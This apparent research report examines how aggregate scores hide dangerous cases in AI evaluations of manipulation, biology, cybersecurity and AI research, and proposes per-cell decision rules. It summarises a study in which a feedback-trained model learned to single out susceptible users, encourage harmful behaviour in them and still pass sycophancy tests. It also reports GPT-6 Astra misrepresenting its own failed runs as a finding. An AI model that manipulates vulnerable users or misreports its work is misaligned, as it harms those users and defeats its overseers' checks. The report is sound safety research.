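Combining the behaviours into one score would hide other failures. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, endorsed delusions even less often than GPT-5.4, but it discouraged users from harming themselves or others only 5% of the time, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4. Failures to discourage self-harm also rose from 30% to 41% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation history.

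This suggests that the affected group may include people who have long conversations, as well as people with some fixed vulnerability. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that a sycophantic chatbot could lead even a perfectly rational person into false beliefs. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes clinicians' reports of a minority of users who drift towards delusions over days or weeks. If that is right, a study that screens participants for mental illness and then gives them a nine-minute conversation would still miss much of the danger. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that it was using "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time.

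Vulnerable people may also use different models from other users. A study in *JAMA Psychiatry* gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements that a person with psychosis might make and 79 ordinary ones, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. All three often responded inappropriately to the statements suggesting psychosis. According to JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, GPT-5 did better than the free version, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference is uncertain. According to the same paper, people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor, which could make them more likely to use the free version. A developer who tests only its best model may therefore be testing one that many vulnerable people don't use.

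### Models that learn whom to manipulate

In all these cases, a model could be treating everyone alike, with some people reacting worse. A model could also learn to treat susceptible people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, users told the model about temptations such as drug use. Most simulated users rewarded good advice, but a few gave a thumbs-up when the model encouraged them to give in.

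Even when only 2% of users were in the second group, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. Ordinary safety training did little to reduce the behaviour and in some cases improved the test scores, which made the model look safer than it was.

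An average would almost completely hide harm to a small group of users. If 2% of users were susceptible and a model gave harmful advice to all of them and to nobody else, the overall rate would be 2%, and a test that included no susceptible users would find 0%. A developer could detect this behaviour by giving the model pairs of requests that differ only in what they reveal about the user, but this would catch only the kinds of vulnerability that the developer thought to include.

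The experiment used simulated users and a model that is far out of date, so it shows that such targeting is possible, not that commercial models do it. Newer evidence suggests that the incentive exists in real use. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A company that trained on those ratings without correcting for this would reward its model for such conversations.

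### Measuring effects without causing harm

No ethics committee would let researchers assign people with psychosis to a chatbot instructed to manipulate them. They would also be hard to recruit, because random samples contain so few of them. Researchers can find them more efficiently through clinics, but clinic patients are already receiving care, and *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes that there are few estimates of how many clinical patients use chatbots for this purpose. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. This should show whether symptoms changed before or after heavy chatbot use, but not what would have happened without it.

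Experiments that try to reduce harm are easier to justify. A company could give a new safeguard to some randomly chosen users a few weeks before others, and compare how the groups do in the meantime. OpenAI's reported 65% reduction in poor responses to signs of psychosis and mania comes from comparing one version of GPT-5 with another. It measures what the model wrote, not whether users recovered or got worse. Hundreds of thousands of users show these signs each week, so OpenAI could easily get a large enough sample. But it would need a way to follow up with people in crisis without invading their privacy, and a good reason to make some of them wait for a safeguard it expected to work.

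## How single scores have misled in biology, cybersecurity and AI research

Persuasion tests measure how far opinions or choices move, while tests in biology, cybersecurity and AI research usually measure whether a person or a model completes a task. The score is the share of tasks completed or questions answered correctly. It can mislead when the test is easier than the real task, when the test omits a step that attackers cannot skip, when the wrong people take part, or when the score averages tasks that have little in common.

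### Written tests and laboratory work in biology

By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the same models help novices in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus, with goals but no instructions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

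The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Five people in the internet group and four in the AI group did so.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (measuring small volumes of liquid) | 78% | 82% | 4 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 14 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | −3 |
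| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 6 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 4 |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | −1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The cell culture difference came closest, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%).

The average success rate across the five tasks was 34% without AI and 39% with it. More than half of that gain came from cell culture, the easiest of the core tasks. The models gave no measurable help with cloning, although the researchers had chosen them partly for their scores on written cloning questions. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner, but requested the right ones at about the same rate as the internet group.

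Hong and colleagues suggest that written tests overstate how much a model helps because experts write the questions. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% on the core tasks, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on average. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group got through. An attacker with more than eight weeks might go on to succeed.

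The researchers fitted a statistical model that pools the five tasks, and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, pooling raises the ratio from an observed 0.79 to an estimated 1.32. This shrinkage, also seen in the persuasion estimates for separate issues, works well if the poor result on cloning was bad luck. But if the AI models really were worse at cloning, as the conversation logs suggest, pooling makes the whole sequence look easier than it was.

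The trial ended in August 2025, so it provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate.

Google DeepMind uses multiple-choice biology tests mainly for reassurance, because a low score suggests that a model cannot help an attacker much. A high score shows only that the model has knowledge an attacker would need. Gemini 3 Pro improved significantly on a written test of general laboratory questions, especially those on cloning, but not on a written test of virology troubleshooting. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the company's alert threshold for biological and similar weapons, and Gemini 3 Pro did not. The company had changed its method in between to focus on real-world harm, so these two results do not by themselves show that the newer model is less dangerous.

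### The same model with trained and untrained users

Outside testers who worked through chemical and biological scenarios with Gemini 3 Pro found that it might save technically trained users time. Less trained users got minimal benefit and were sometimes worse off, because the answers lacked detail and added little to public sources.

An average over trained and untrained users could be near zero. Suppose a model saves each trained user 20 hours and slows each untrained user by 2 hours. In a test with one trained person for every nine untrained ones, the average saving is (20 − 9 × 2) / 10, or 0.2 hours. That figure could somewhat reassure a developer worried about novices, but it would badly understate the model's help to a group that already includes a biologist.

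Google DeepMind gives no numbers for the testers' finding, so it is weak evidence about the size of the difference. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect of AI on cell culture. That result is also inconclusive, because they recruited only novices, 84% of whom scored in the bottom third of the experience scale. To answer the question, researchers would have to recruit trained people on purpose, much as they have to seek out vulnerable users for a persuasion study.

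### Single skills and complete attacks in cybersecurity

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, each covering a single skill, such as writing code that exploits a known flaw. The model solved 11, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and passed the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of a newer set of 13 challenges, which simulate complete attacks with several stages, from start to finish, and the company concluded that the model was below the critical level.

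The two results are less contradictory than they seem, partly because of how the company counts successes. It counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 10 to 200 attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 98% chance of solving a challenge at least once in 200 attempts (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰), but only an 18% chance in 10. A model that usually fails could therefore still score 11 out of 12. If an attack had four stages and the model succeeded at each 2% of the time, with no second tries, it would complete the attack about once in six million attempts. Counting the best attempt is therefore appropriate only for attackers who can retry easily and unnoticed.

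Gemini 3 Pro's zero doesn't rule out some ability to complete attacks of this kind. If it could solve one in five, it would still have about a 5% chance of failing all 13. A score that counts only finished attacks is also the same for a model that fails at the first stage and one that fails at the last. The model that reaches the last stage is much more useful to a skilled attacker, who may be able to finish without help. It may also be only one release away from completing the attack.

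It therefore makes sense to use the easier test for the alert threshold and the harder one for the critical level, because single-skill scores rise first and give a warning, while complete attacks are closer to the harm itself. Either score alone would have been misleading. The single-skill score would have made the model look capable of serious attacks, and the complete-attack score would have made it look no more capable than the Gemini 2.5 models.

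The biology trial shows that multiplying the success rates for separate stages is a poor substitute for testing the whole attack. In the internet group, 14 people succeeded at cloning and 9 at virus production. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, about two people would have managed both, yet five completed the entire core sequence. The same calculation also gives about two for the AI group, where four people completed the sequence. Some people were better at laboratory work or kept at it for longer, so those who succeeded at one stage were more likely to succeed at the other. The weakest-step rule did better here. It gave upper limits of 12% for the internet group and 16% for the AI group, and both groups' completion rates were below those limits.

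Gemini 3 Pro's results are a year old, and newer models are much stronger, including the Astra model that met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of exploiting software flaws. Neither tests complete attacks, so neither shows how many of the 13 challenges GPT-6 Astra would solve. But the scores are so far apart that, with a threshold of 50%, the developer's choice of test would decide whether the model crossed it.

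### The average on RE-Bench

For AI research, Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering problems that each take a skilled person several hours. DeepMind left out two that need internet access. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as the Gemini 2.5 models on three of the remaining five. Its score roughly doubled on the other two, one about how a model's performance changes with scale and one about making training code faster. Its aggregate score stayed substantially below the alert threshold.

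Whether the aggregate was the right number depends on what the threshold is meant to prevent. A model reaches Google DeepMind's automation level if it could take over everything done by "any team of researchers at Google" that works on making AI more capable, at a similar cost. An average score can't show whether a model meets this definition, whichever way "any" is read. If it means every team, the lowest scores matter most, because a single kind of work the model cannot do keeps it below the level. The highest scores matter most if "any" means at least one team, since some team may do little except the kind of work at which the model excels.

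On the first reading, Gemini 3 Pro was clearly below the level, since it had not improved on three of the five problems. On the second, two problems are too few to tell whether it reached the level, and a doubled score can still be low.

The company has another threshold, for models that substantially speed up AI progress. Here the right calculation is neither the average nor the maximum. If task k takes a share w_k of researchers' time and a model makes it s_k times as fast, the overall speed-up is

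S = 1 / Σ(w_k / s_k).

Suppose that five kinds of task take equal time and a model makes two of them ten times as fast. The average of the five speed-ups is (10 + 10 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 4.6, but the work as a whole is only 1 / (0.04 + 0.6), or about 1.6, times as fast. Even if the two tasks took no time at all, the overall speed-up would be below 1.7. This is Amdahl's law, and it supports the company's conclusion, because progress on two problems out of five does little to speed up the whole.

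However, researchers can change what they work on. If they moved to projects in which the two fast tasks made up 80% of the work, the speed-up would be 1 / (0.08 + 0.2), or about 3.6. So it was worth investigating the doubled scores despite the low aggregate, and especially whether researchers were already shifting towards such projects.

The RE-Bench aggregate also mixes two kinds of score. It uses the best of 16 attempts on four problems and the mean on the scaling problem, where the model cannot see its own scores and so could not pick out its best attempt. Each choice makes sense, but the average then combines a model's best performance with its typical performance.

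### Time horizons in different domains

METR measures AI systems by their 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a horizon measured on these tasks does not apply to every other kind of work.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, mathematics contests and science questions. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use (operating ordinary programs by looking at the screen). A model with a horizon of 100 minutes in software would therefore have had a horizon of only 1 to 2.5 minutes in visual computer use. If a harm pathway depended on such work, relying on the software figure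 would have greatly overstated the danger.

METR warns that the result for any one benchmark is noisy, and it had few benchmarks for computer use. Models have since improved a lot at computer use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, whose predecessor was one of METR's sources. Converting a percentage into a horizon requires knowing how long the tasks take people, so it is unclear how much of the gap remains.

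A horizon can also hide variation within a domain. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks it never fails might account for half the possible harm in such a set.

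Current models are also starting to exceed the range that the measure covers reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

### Two models with the same index and different work

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is a broader aggregate still, combining many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on it, but they differed on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested both models and four others on such tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the standard Epoch AI applies to its employees, and Fable 5.2 met 82%. No model fully met the standard on any task.

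Seventeen points is a large gap for two models with the same index, but it rests on few tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that an earlier round, in October, used 11. If the November round was about as large, and the gap between the models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average gap would be 25/√11, or 7.5 points. The true gap could then be anywhere from about 2 to 32 points. In the October round, the two models' predecessors, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied at 65%.

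The 65% average is itself misleading. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a person who handed in work of this quality would have had it rejected or sent back for revision, and that models may have earned their points on the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Most of the work may have been fine, but the conclusion was wrong. Epoch AI also dropped a chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing tasks once models master them keeps a test useful for tracking progress, but it lowers the average and hides the tasks that AI can now take over.

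Other comparisons show similar differences within the overall score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, 164 to 167. Mantell and Stewart give Fable 5.1 an index of 166, so the two-point lead is probably too small to mean much. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 domains, including biology, cybersecurity and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, yet they call it bad at software engineering. A developer worried about automated AI research would want to know about that weakness before drawing conclusions from the overall ranking.

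### The case for aggregates

The best argument for a single score is that abilities tend to rise together. A model that is better at programming is usually better at mathematics and science questions too, so a broad average says something about tasks that nobody tested. METR's method builds on this idea. It gives each model one level of ability and treats the time a task takes people as its difficulty. The probability of success is

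P = 1 / (1 + exp[β(log₂ t − log₂ h)]),

where t is the length of the task, h is the model's horizon, and β (beta) measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β averages about 0.6, so each doubling in length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon should then succeed on about 86% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of 8-hour ones.

Horizons in software, mathematics and science all fell within the same range, which supports the idea of a common ability. But the formula does not work everywhere. METR found that a video's length hardly affects how well models answer questions about it, and that in one set of freelance programming jobs, price did not predict whether a model could do the job.

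Aggregates are also less noisy than scores on subsets of their tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set contained only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range where most of the progress in 2025 occurred. With 14 tasks, a success rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 26 percentage points. Even the full set gives wide intervals. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

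High reliability is even harder to measure. METR estimates that it would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths to find the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, because a model with a true failure rate of 1% would be expected to fail only three of them. Running one task hundreds of times does not make up for having too few tasks, just as recruiting more people does not make up for testing too few political issues.

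A developer who reacted to every high score on a single task would raise many false alarms. The doubled scores on RE-Bench could be false alarms, since they are the two largest of five gains, though each is based on 24 runs.

The argument from correlation is weaker when a developer is deciding about one new model. Suppose a model's score in each domain is the sum of a general ability and a specific part, with standard deviations σ_g and σ_s across models, and the specific parts are unrelated. The correlation between two domains is

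r = σ_g² / (σ_g² + σ_s²).

General ability varies widely among models from many years. If σ_g is 10 and σ_s is 2, the correlation is 0.96. Among the leading models of a single season, σ_g might be only 2, and the correlation would fall to 0.5. The few models close to a threshold can therefore produce large surprises even when the correlation across all models is high. Lee's figures fit this pattern. The top three models on the index scored 166, 164 and 162, a range of 4 points, while GPT-6 Astra's scores for mathematics and software engineering were 6 points apart.

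A high correlation between domains also doesn't mean that models perform at the same level in each. If horizons in computer use were always exactly one-fiftieth of those in software, the correlation would be perfect, but a one-hour threshold would mean something quite different in each domain. A stable ratio would at least let a developer convert one horizon into the other, and METR did find that horizons in the two domains were growing at similar rates. Nobody has a comparable conversion from written biology tests to laboratory work. The 2025 trial gives one data point, and researchers would need a second trial with newer models to learn whether higher written scores bring more success in the laboratory.

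## Writing a decision rule that allows for variation

To catch a model that is dangerous on one topic without reacting to every lucky result, a developer needs to write the decision rule before testing. The rule needs to cover individual results as well as the average.

### What to settle before testing

The harm pathway comes first, since it determines whether the average, the strongest topic or the weakest step matters. The developer then lists the cells, each a combination of issue, domain, place and subgroup, and records how severe the harm would be in each. Every cell gets a limit on the model's effect. The developer also states what chance it will accept that the true effect is above the limit, and what it will do if the model fails. An invented example might look like this:

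| Cell | Limit | Accepted chance that the true effect is higher | Response if the model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| National referendum, voters in that country | 5 pp | 5% | Block covert persuasion about the referendum and retest before the vote |
| Refusing a recommended medical treatment, adults | 2 pp | 1% | No release for medical use until a safeguard passes the same test |
| Choosing between investment funds, small investors | 10 pp | 10% | Verify financial firms that use the model and monitor conversations about investing |
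| Everyday political questions, average over a random sample of issues | 8 pp | 10% | Strengthen safeguards for the whole model |

The last row keeps a limit on the average because harm from everyday use adds up. Twenty cells just under their limits could together account for more harm than one cell above its limit.

Anterola and colleagues propose a way to calculate such a total for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They use Murray and colleagues' method to calculate the expected yearly harm for each pathway, subtract the harm expected without AI, and add up the results. They then multiply the sum by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for open access through a programming interface, lower if only vetted users have access, and possibly higher if anyone can download and modify the model. A developer could use the same factor to set different limits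 for different kinds of release.

European rules already require some of this. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, developers must judge whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. They must define measurable tiers and add a safety margin for later model improvements, weaknesses in the tests and safeguard failures. Developers may use other criteria instead of tiers only for risks outside the Code's list of four. Manipulation is on that list, so OpenAI's decision to publish no manipulation tier is hard to reconcile with the Code. But the Code does not require separate limits for topics, countries or groups within a risk, so a developer could comply with a single manipulation tier based on an average.

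*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' frameworks partly on whether they state a maximum risk for each domain, preferably as a probability and a severity. OpenAI's framework scored 16% for setting a risk tolerance, with partial credit for defining severe harm.

### Five rules compared

Suppose a developer tests twenty cells, each with a limit of 10 pp, and attitudes have a standard deviation of 16.5 pp after adjustment for starting views. Model A from the earlier example has an effect of 7 pp in every cell, so any alarm about it is false. Model C, which is also imaginary, has an effect of 15 pp in one cell and 6.6 pp in the other nineteen, so its average is also 7 pp. A good rule would stop model C and allow model A.

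A limit on the average lets both through. The only error here is missing model C, which happens every time. Recruiting more people doesn't prevent it, because model C's true average is well below 10 pp.

The opposite rule is to raise an alarm if any cell's estimate exceeds the limit. With 171 people per condition in each cell, each estimate has a standard error of about 1.8 pp. The rule almost always catches model C, but it also raises a false alarm about model A 61% of the time.

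A significance test for each cell reduces false alarms, but the number of cells still matters. If each of twenty independent cells has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

That is the worst case, in which every true effect is exactly at the limit. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of cells, so that each cell has a 0.25% chance. The price is a larger experiment. The number of people needed in each condition is

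n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / d²,

where σ is the standard deviation, d is the difference to detect, z₁ depends on the accepted rate of false alarms and z₂ on the chance of detecting a real difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect 5 pp above the limit, a conventional two-sided test at the 5% level needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 16.5² / 5², or about 171 people. With the correction, z₁ rises from 1.96 to 3.02 and the number to about 326. Twenty cells with two conditions each then need about 13,000 people. A one-sided test, which looks only for effects above the limit, would reduce the 326 to 290.

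Even this larger test misses most cells that are only slightly over the limit. If the true effect in a cell were 12 pp, the corrected test would detect it about 7% of the time.

An upper-bound rule reverses the burden of proof. The developer shrinks each estimate towards the average, calculates an upper bound, and fails the model if any upper bound exceeds 10 pp. If true effects vary between cells with a standard deviation of 3 pp, as they may across British political issues, the 95% upper bound with 171 people per condition is about 2.5 pp above the shrunken estimate. Models A and C would both almost certainly fail. Model A would fail because a cell passes only if its original estimate is below about 7.6 pp, and some of the twenty estimates will exceed that by chance. Giving model A an 80% chance of passing would take about 34,000 people. A model with a true effect of 3 pp in every cell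 would pass about 99% of the time with only 6,840 people, so the rule needs a larger sample mainly for models near the limit.

The last rule has two stages. The developer first screens all twenty cells with 60 people per condition, then retests the five highest with new participants, using 325 per condition and a correction for five tests. The two stages need 5,650 people in total. Model C's dangerous cell has about a 98% chance of reaching the second stage and a 90% chance of being detected there, which makes 88% overall.

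| Rule | People | Chance of a false alarm about model A | Chance of catching model C's dangerous cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average above 10 pp | 6,840 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Any estimate above 10 pp | 6,840 | 61% | Over 99% |
| Any cell significantly above 10 pp, corrected for twenty tests | 13,040 | About 0 | 80% |
| Any upper bound on a shrunken estimate above 10 pp | 6,840 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
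| Screen twenty cells, retest the top five | 5,650 | About 0 | 88% |

The two-stage rule does best in this example, but the example favors it because model C has only one dangerous cell, which stands out from the rest. If the true effects in the other nineteen cells varied with a standard deviation of 3 pp, the dangerous cell's chance of reaching the second stage would fall to about 95%. If ten cells were over the limit, retesting five would miss at least half of them, though one confirmed cell would be enough to stop the model.

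The retest needs new participants because chance partly determines which cells the screen selects. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) measures this problem in simulated medical trials. After software searched the data for a harmed subgroup, the uncorrected estimate overstated the hazard ratio, a measure of relative risk, by 63% in a borderline case with no real harm and by 10% when the harm was real. A developer who reported the screening results as final would therefore overstate harm, especially in cells with little or no real harm.

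The two stages also need different standards. *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies* (2026), a tutorial on medical trials, recommends controlling the chance of even one false alarm when researchers want to confirm a finding. For exploration with many candidates, it says it is often preferable to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Several false alarms are acceptable in a screen because the retest will remove most of them.

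### Proof of danger or proof of safety

When the data are inconclusive about whether a model is dangerous, it passes under a significance test but fails under an upper bound. Statistics cannot determine which rule is right, because that depends on how bad it would be to pass a dangerous model or to fail a safe one.

Engineers who approve manufacturing processes face a similar choice. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives the standard solution, which in terms of AI thresholds is to approve a cell only if the probability that its true effect exceeds the limit is at most

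α = C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss).

C_alarm is the loss from needless safeguards and C_miss is the loss from overlooking a dangerous cell. If a miss would be 19 times as bad as a false alarm, α is 1/20, or 5%. If the two errors were equally bad, α would be 50%, which means comparing the estimate with the limit and ignoring the uncertainty. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) shows how to turn the ratio of losses into a margin measured in standard errors. At a ratio of 9 to 1, an estimate has to be 1.28 standard errors below the limit. With 171 people per condition, that means below about 7.7 pp.

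The accepted chances in the invented table therefore imply ratios of 19 to 1 for the referendum, 99 to 1 for medical treatment and 9 to 1 for investments. A developer may find these ratios easier to defend in public than an unexplained 5%. The developer should avoid counting the same severity twice, which may happen in the medical row because it combines a low limit with a low accepted chance.

A stricter standard also requires a larger test. If a model has no effect on treatment decisions, the developer needs about 1,370 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect is below 2 pp, with a 1% accepted chance of error. If a model has a 5 pp effect on investment choices, the developer needs only about 100 people in each condition to show that it meets the looser standard in the investment row.

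Even a very large experiment may not show which side of the limit a true effect is on if the two are very close. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) finds that wrong verdicts are most likely near the limit. If a developer only compares the estimate with the limit, a cell whose true effect is exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of passing, however many people take part. The developer should decide in advance when to stop testing and treat any cell still unresolved at that point as a failure. Otherwise it could repeat the test until the model passed.

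### An invented limit applied to Gemini 3 Pro

The nine manipulation studies of Gemini 3 Pro show how much the choice of rule can matter with real data. Google DeepMind does not publish its limit, so this example uses an invented one, an odds ratio of 3, and cannot show whether the model crossed the real one.

When the model is explicitly instructed to manipulate, the odds ratio for strengthened beliefs is 1.77 with all three domains pooled. A rule based on the average would pass the model comfortably. In finance alone, Akbulut and colleagues found an odds ratio of 4.76 (95% confidence interval 3.65 to 6.21), so the model exceeds the invented limit even at the lower end of the interval. The study made 24 such comparisons with the information cards across both kinds of instruction. A Bonferroni correction for all 24 would lower the bottom of the interval only to about 3.1.

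Flipped beliefs in finance are a harder case because the odds ratio is 3.44, but its interval, 2.63 to 4.51, includes the threshold of 3. The model fails if the rule uses the estimate or the upper bound, and passes if the developer must prove that the ratio is above 3. With explicit instructions, all ten other combinations of domain and outcome have upper bounds below 3 and would pass under any of these rules.

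Shrinking the finance result for strengthened beliefs towards the average of the three domains lowers it only from 4.76 to about 4.6, because the sampling error is small compared with the differences between domains. A two-stage rule would trigger a retest in finance, preferably with a better comparison condition.

An odds ratio is also an awkward unit for a limit. At a ratio of 3, the share of people who strengthen a belief could rise from 17% to 38%, or from 47% to 73%. An outcome that happens to 1% of people would rise to only 2.9%. A developer who cares about the number of people harmed should set the limit in percentage points and report the odds ratio alongside it.

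### Safeguards for one domain or for the whole model

If a model fails only in finance, the developer could limit the added safeguards to conversations about money. Google DeepMind's process allows for this, since the company says it tailors its measures "to each risk and use case". Its options include monitoring, account moderation, user verification and further safety training. For example, a company could require firms that offer investment advice to verify their identity, while leaving the model unchanged for people who want help with an essay.

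Domain-specific safeguards preserve more of a model's usefulness, but they depend on recognising the domain. Suppose software identifies 95% of conversations about investing, and a safeguard halves the model's effect in those conversations. The average effect across all investing conversations then falls to 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05, or 52.5% of its original level. When the harm comes from ordinary use, that is almost as good as the 50% that perfect recognition would achieve. But a fraudster who learns to phrase requests so that the software misses them would still get the full effect.

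The risk of theft may also justify stronger security for the whole model when only one cell fails, because someone who steals the model can remove its safeguards and use it in any domain. Google DeepMind recommends the same security level for its manipulation threshold as for its biological weapons threshold, even though it thinks harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and society could partly defend itself.

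The right response also depends on why the model failed. If effects rose in most cells and finance was only the first to exceed its limit, safeguards for finance alone would soon be out of date. A narrow repair makes more sense when the cause is specific to one cell, such as a gap in the model's safety training. After either kind of repair, the developer should retest the model in the failed cell with new participants. Good results in other cells are poor evidence that the repair worked, because a safeguard that works on one topic may fail on another.

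### Cells that nobody has tested

No developer can test every cell. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) points out that the number of subgroups grows exponentially as evaluators combine traits. Six traits with four categories each make 4,096 groups. The rule therefore needs a default for untested cells.

For untested cells of the same kind as the tested ones, such as other British policy issues, the upper end of the prediction interval is a better default estimate than the average or the worst tested result. Using the average repeats the mistake the rule was meant to avoid. Using the worst result may be too strict if that cell is unusual, and too lenient if the developer tested only easy cells. If the average effect is 7 pp and the between-issue spread is 3 pp, the one-sided 95% upper end is 7 + 1.645 × 3, or about 12 pp. With a limit of 10 pp and the same spread, the developer could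 treat untested issues as safe only if the average were below about 5 pp.

This method fails for a new domain because three domains (policy, finance and health) are too few to support a prediction. Based on their results for strengthened beliefs, a 95% prediction interval for the odds ratio in a fourth domain, such as companionship, would run from about 0.04 to 100. The European Commission's Code endorses the precautionary principle where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. A developer could apply this principle by releasing the model with its strictest manipulation safeguards in untested high-stakes domains, then relaxing them if tests went well.

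A decision rule should treat a cell with very few tests much like an untested one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates what evaluators can conclude when they send a model many prompts and get no harmful replies. With 520 prompts, the 95% upper bound on the true rate of harmful replies is 0.57%. But if evaluators spread those prompts evenly over twenty cells, each cell has only 26 prompts and an upper bound of about 11%. Evaluators would need nearly 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply when the true rate is one in a thousand, and they would need that many in each cell to apply the same standard there.

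### Retesting by topic of use

After release, a developer can see which topics people discuss with the model. If relationship advice grows from 1% of conversations to 10%, it may need its own cell. Under the European Commission's Code, developers must update their report on a model if changes in its use undermine their reasons for considering it safe. For their most capable models, they must usually send an update at least every six months.

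Reading enough conversations on every topic would be slow. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, offer a cheaper method. A language model grades every conversation, and people grade a random sample. The estimate for a topic is

average AI grade + average of (human grade − AI grade) in the sample.

If the AI grader flags 4% of conversations about investing as manipulative, and human graders flag 2 percentage points more in the sample, the estimate is 6%. The full method also adjusts the weight given to the AI grades and shrinks the estimates for topics with few human grades. On two datasets where the researchers knew every true answer, it gave more accurate estimates than treating each topic separately, and its intervals contained the truth about as often as they should.

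The sample must be random. Kawano and colleagues also simulated a sample in which graders were about twice as likely to see responses that users had rejected, as might happen if a company mainly reviewed complaints. Collecting more grades did not remove the resulting bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

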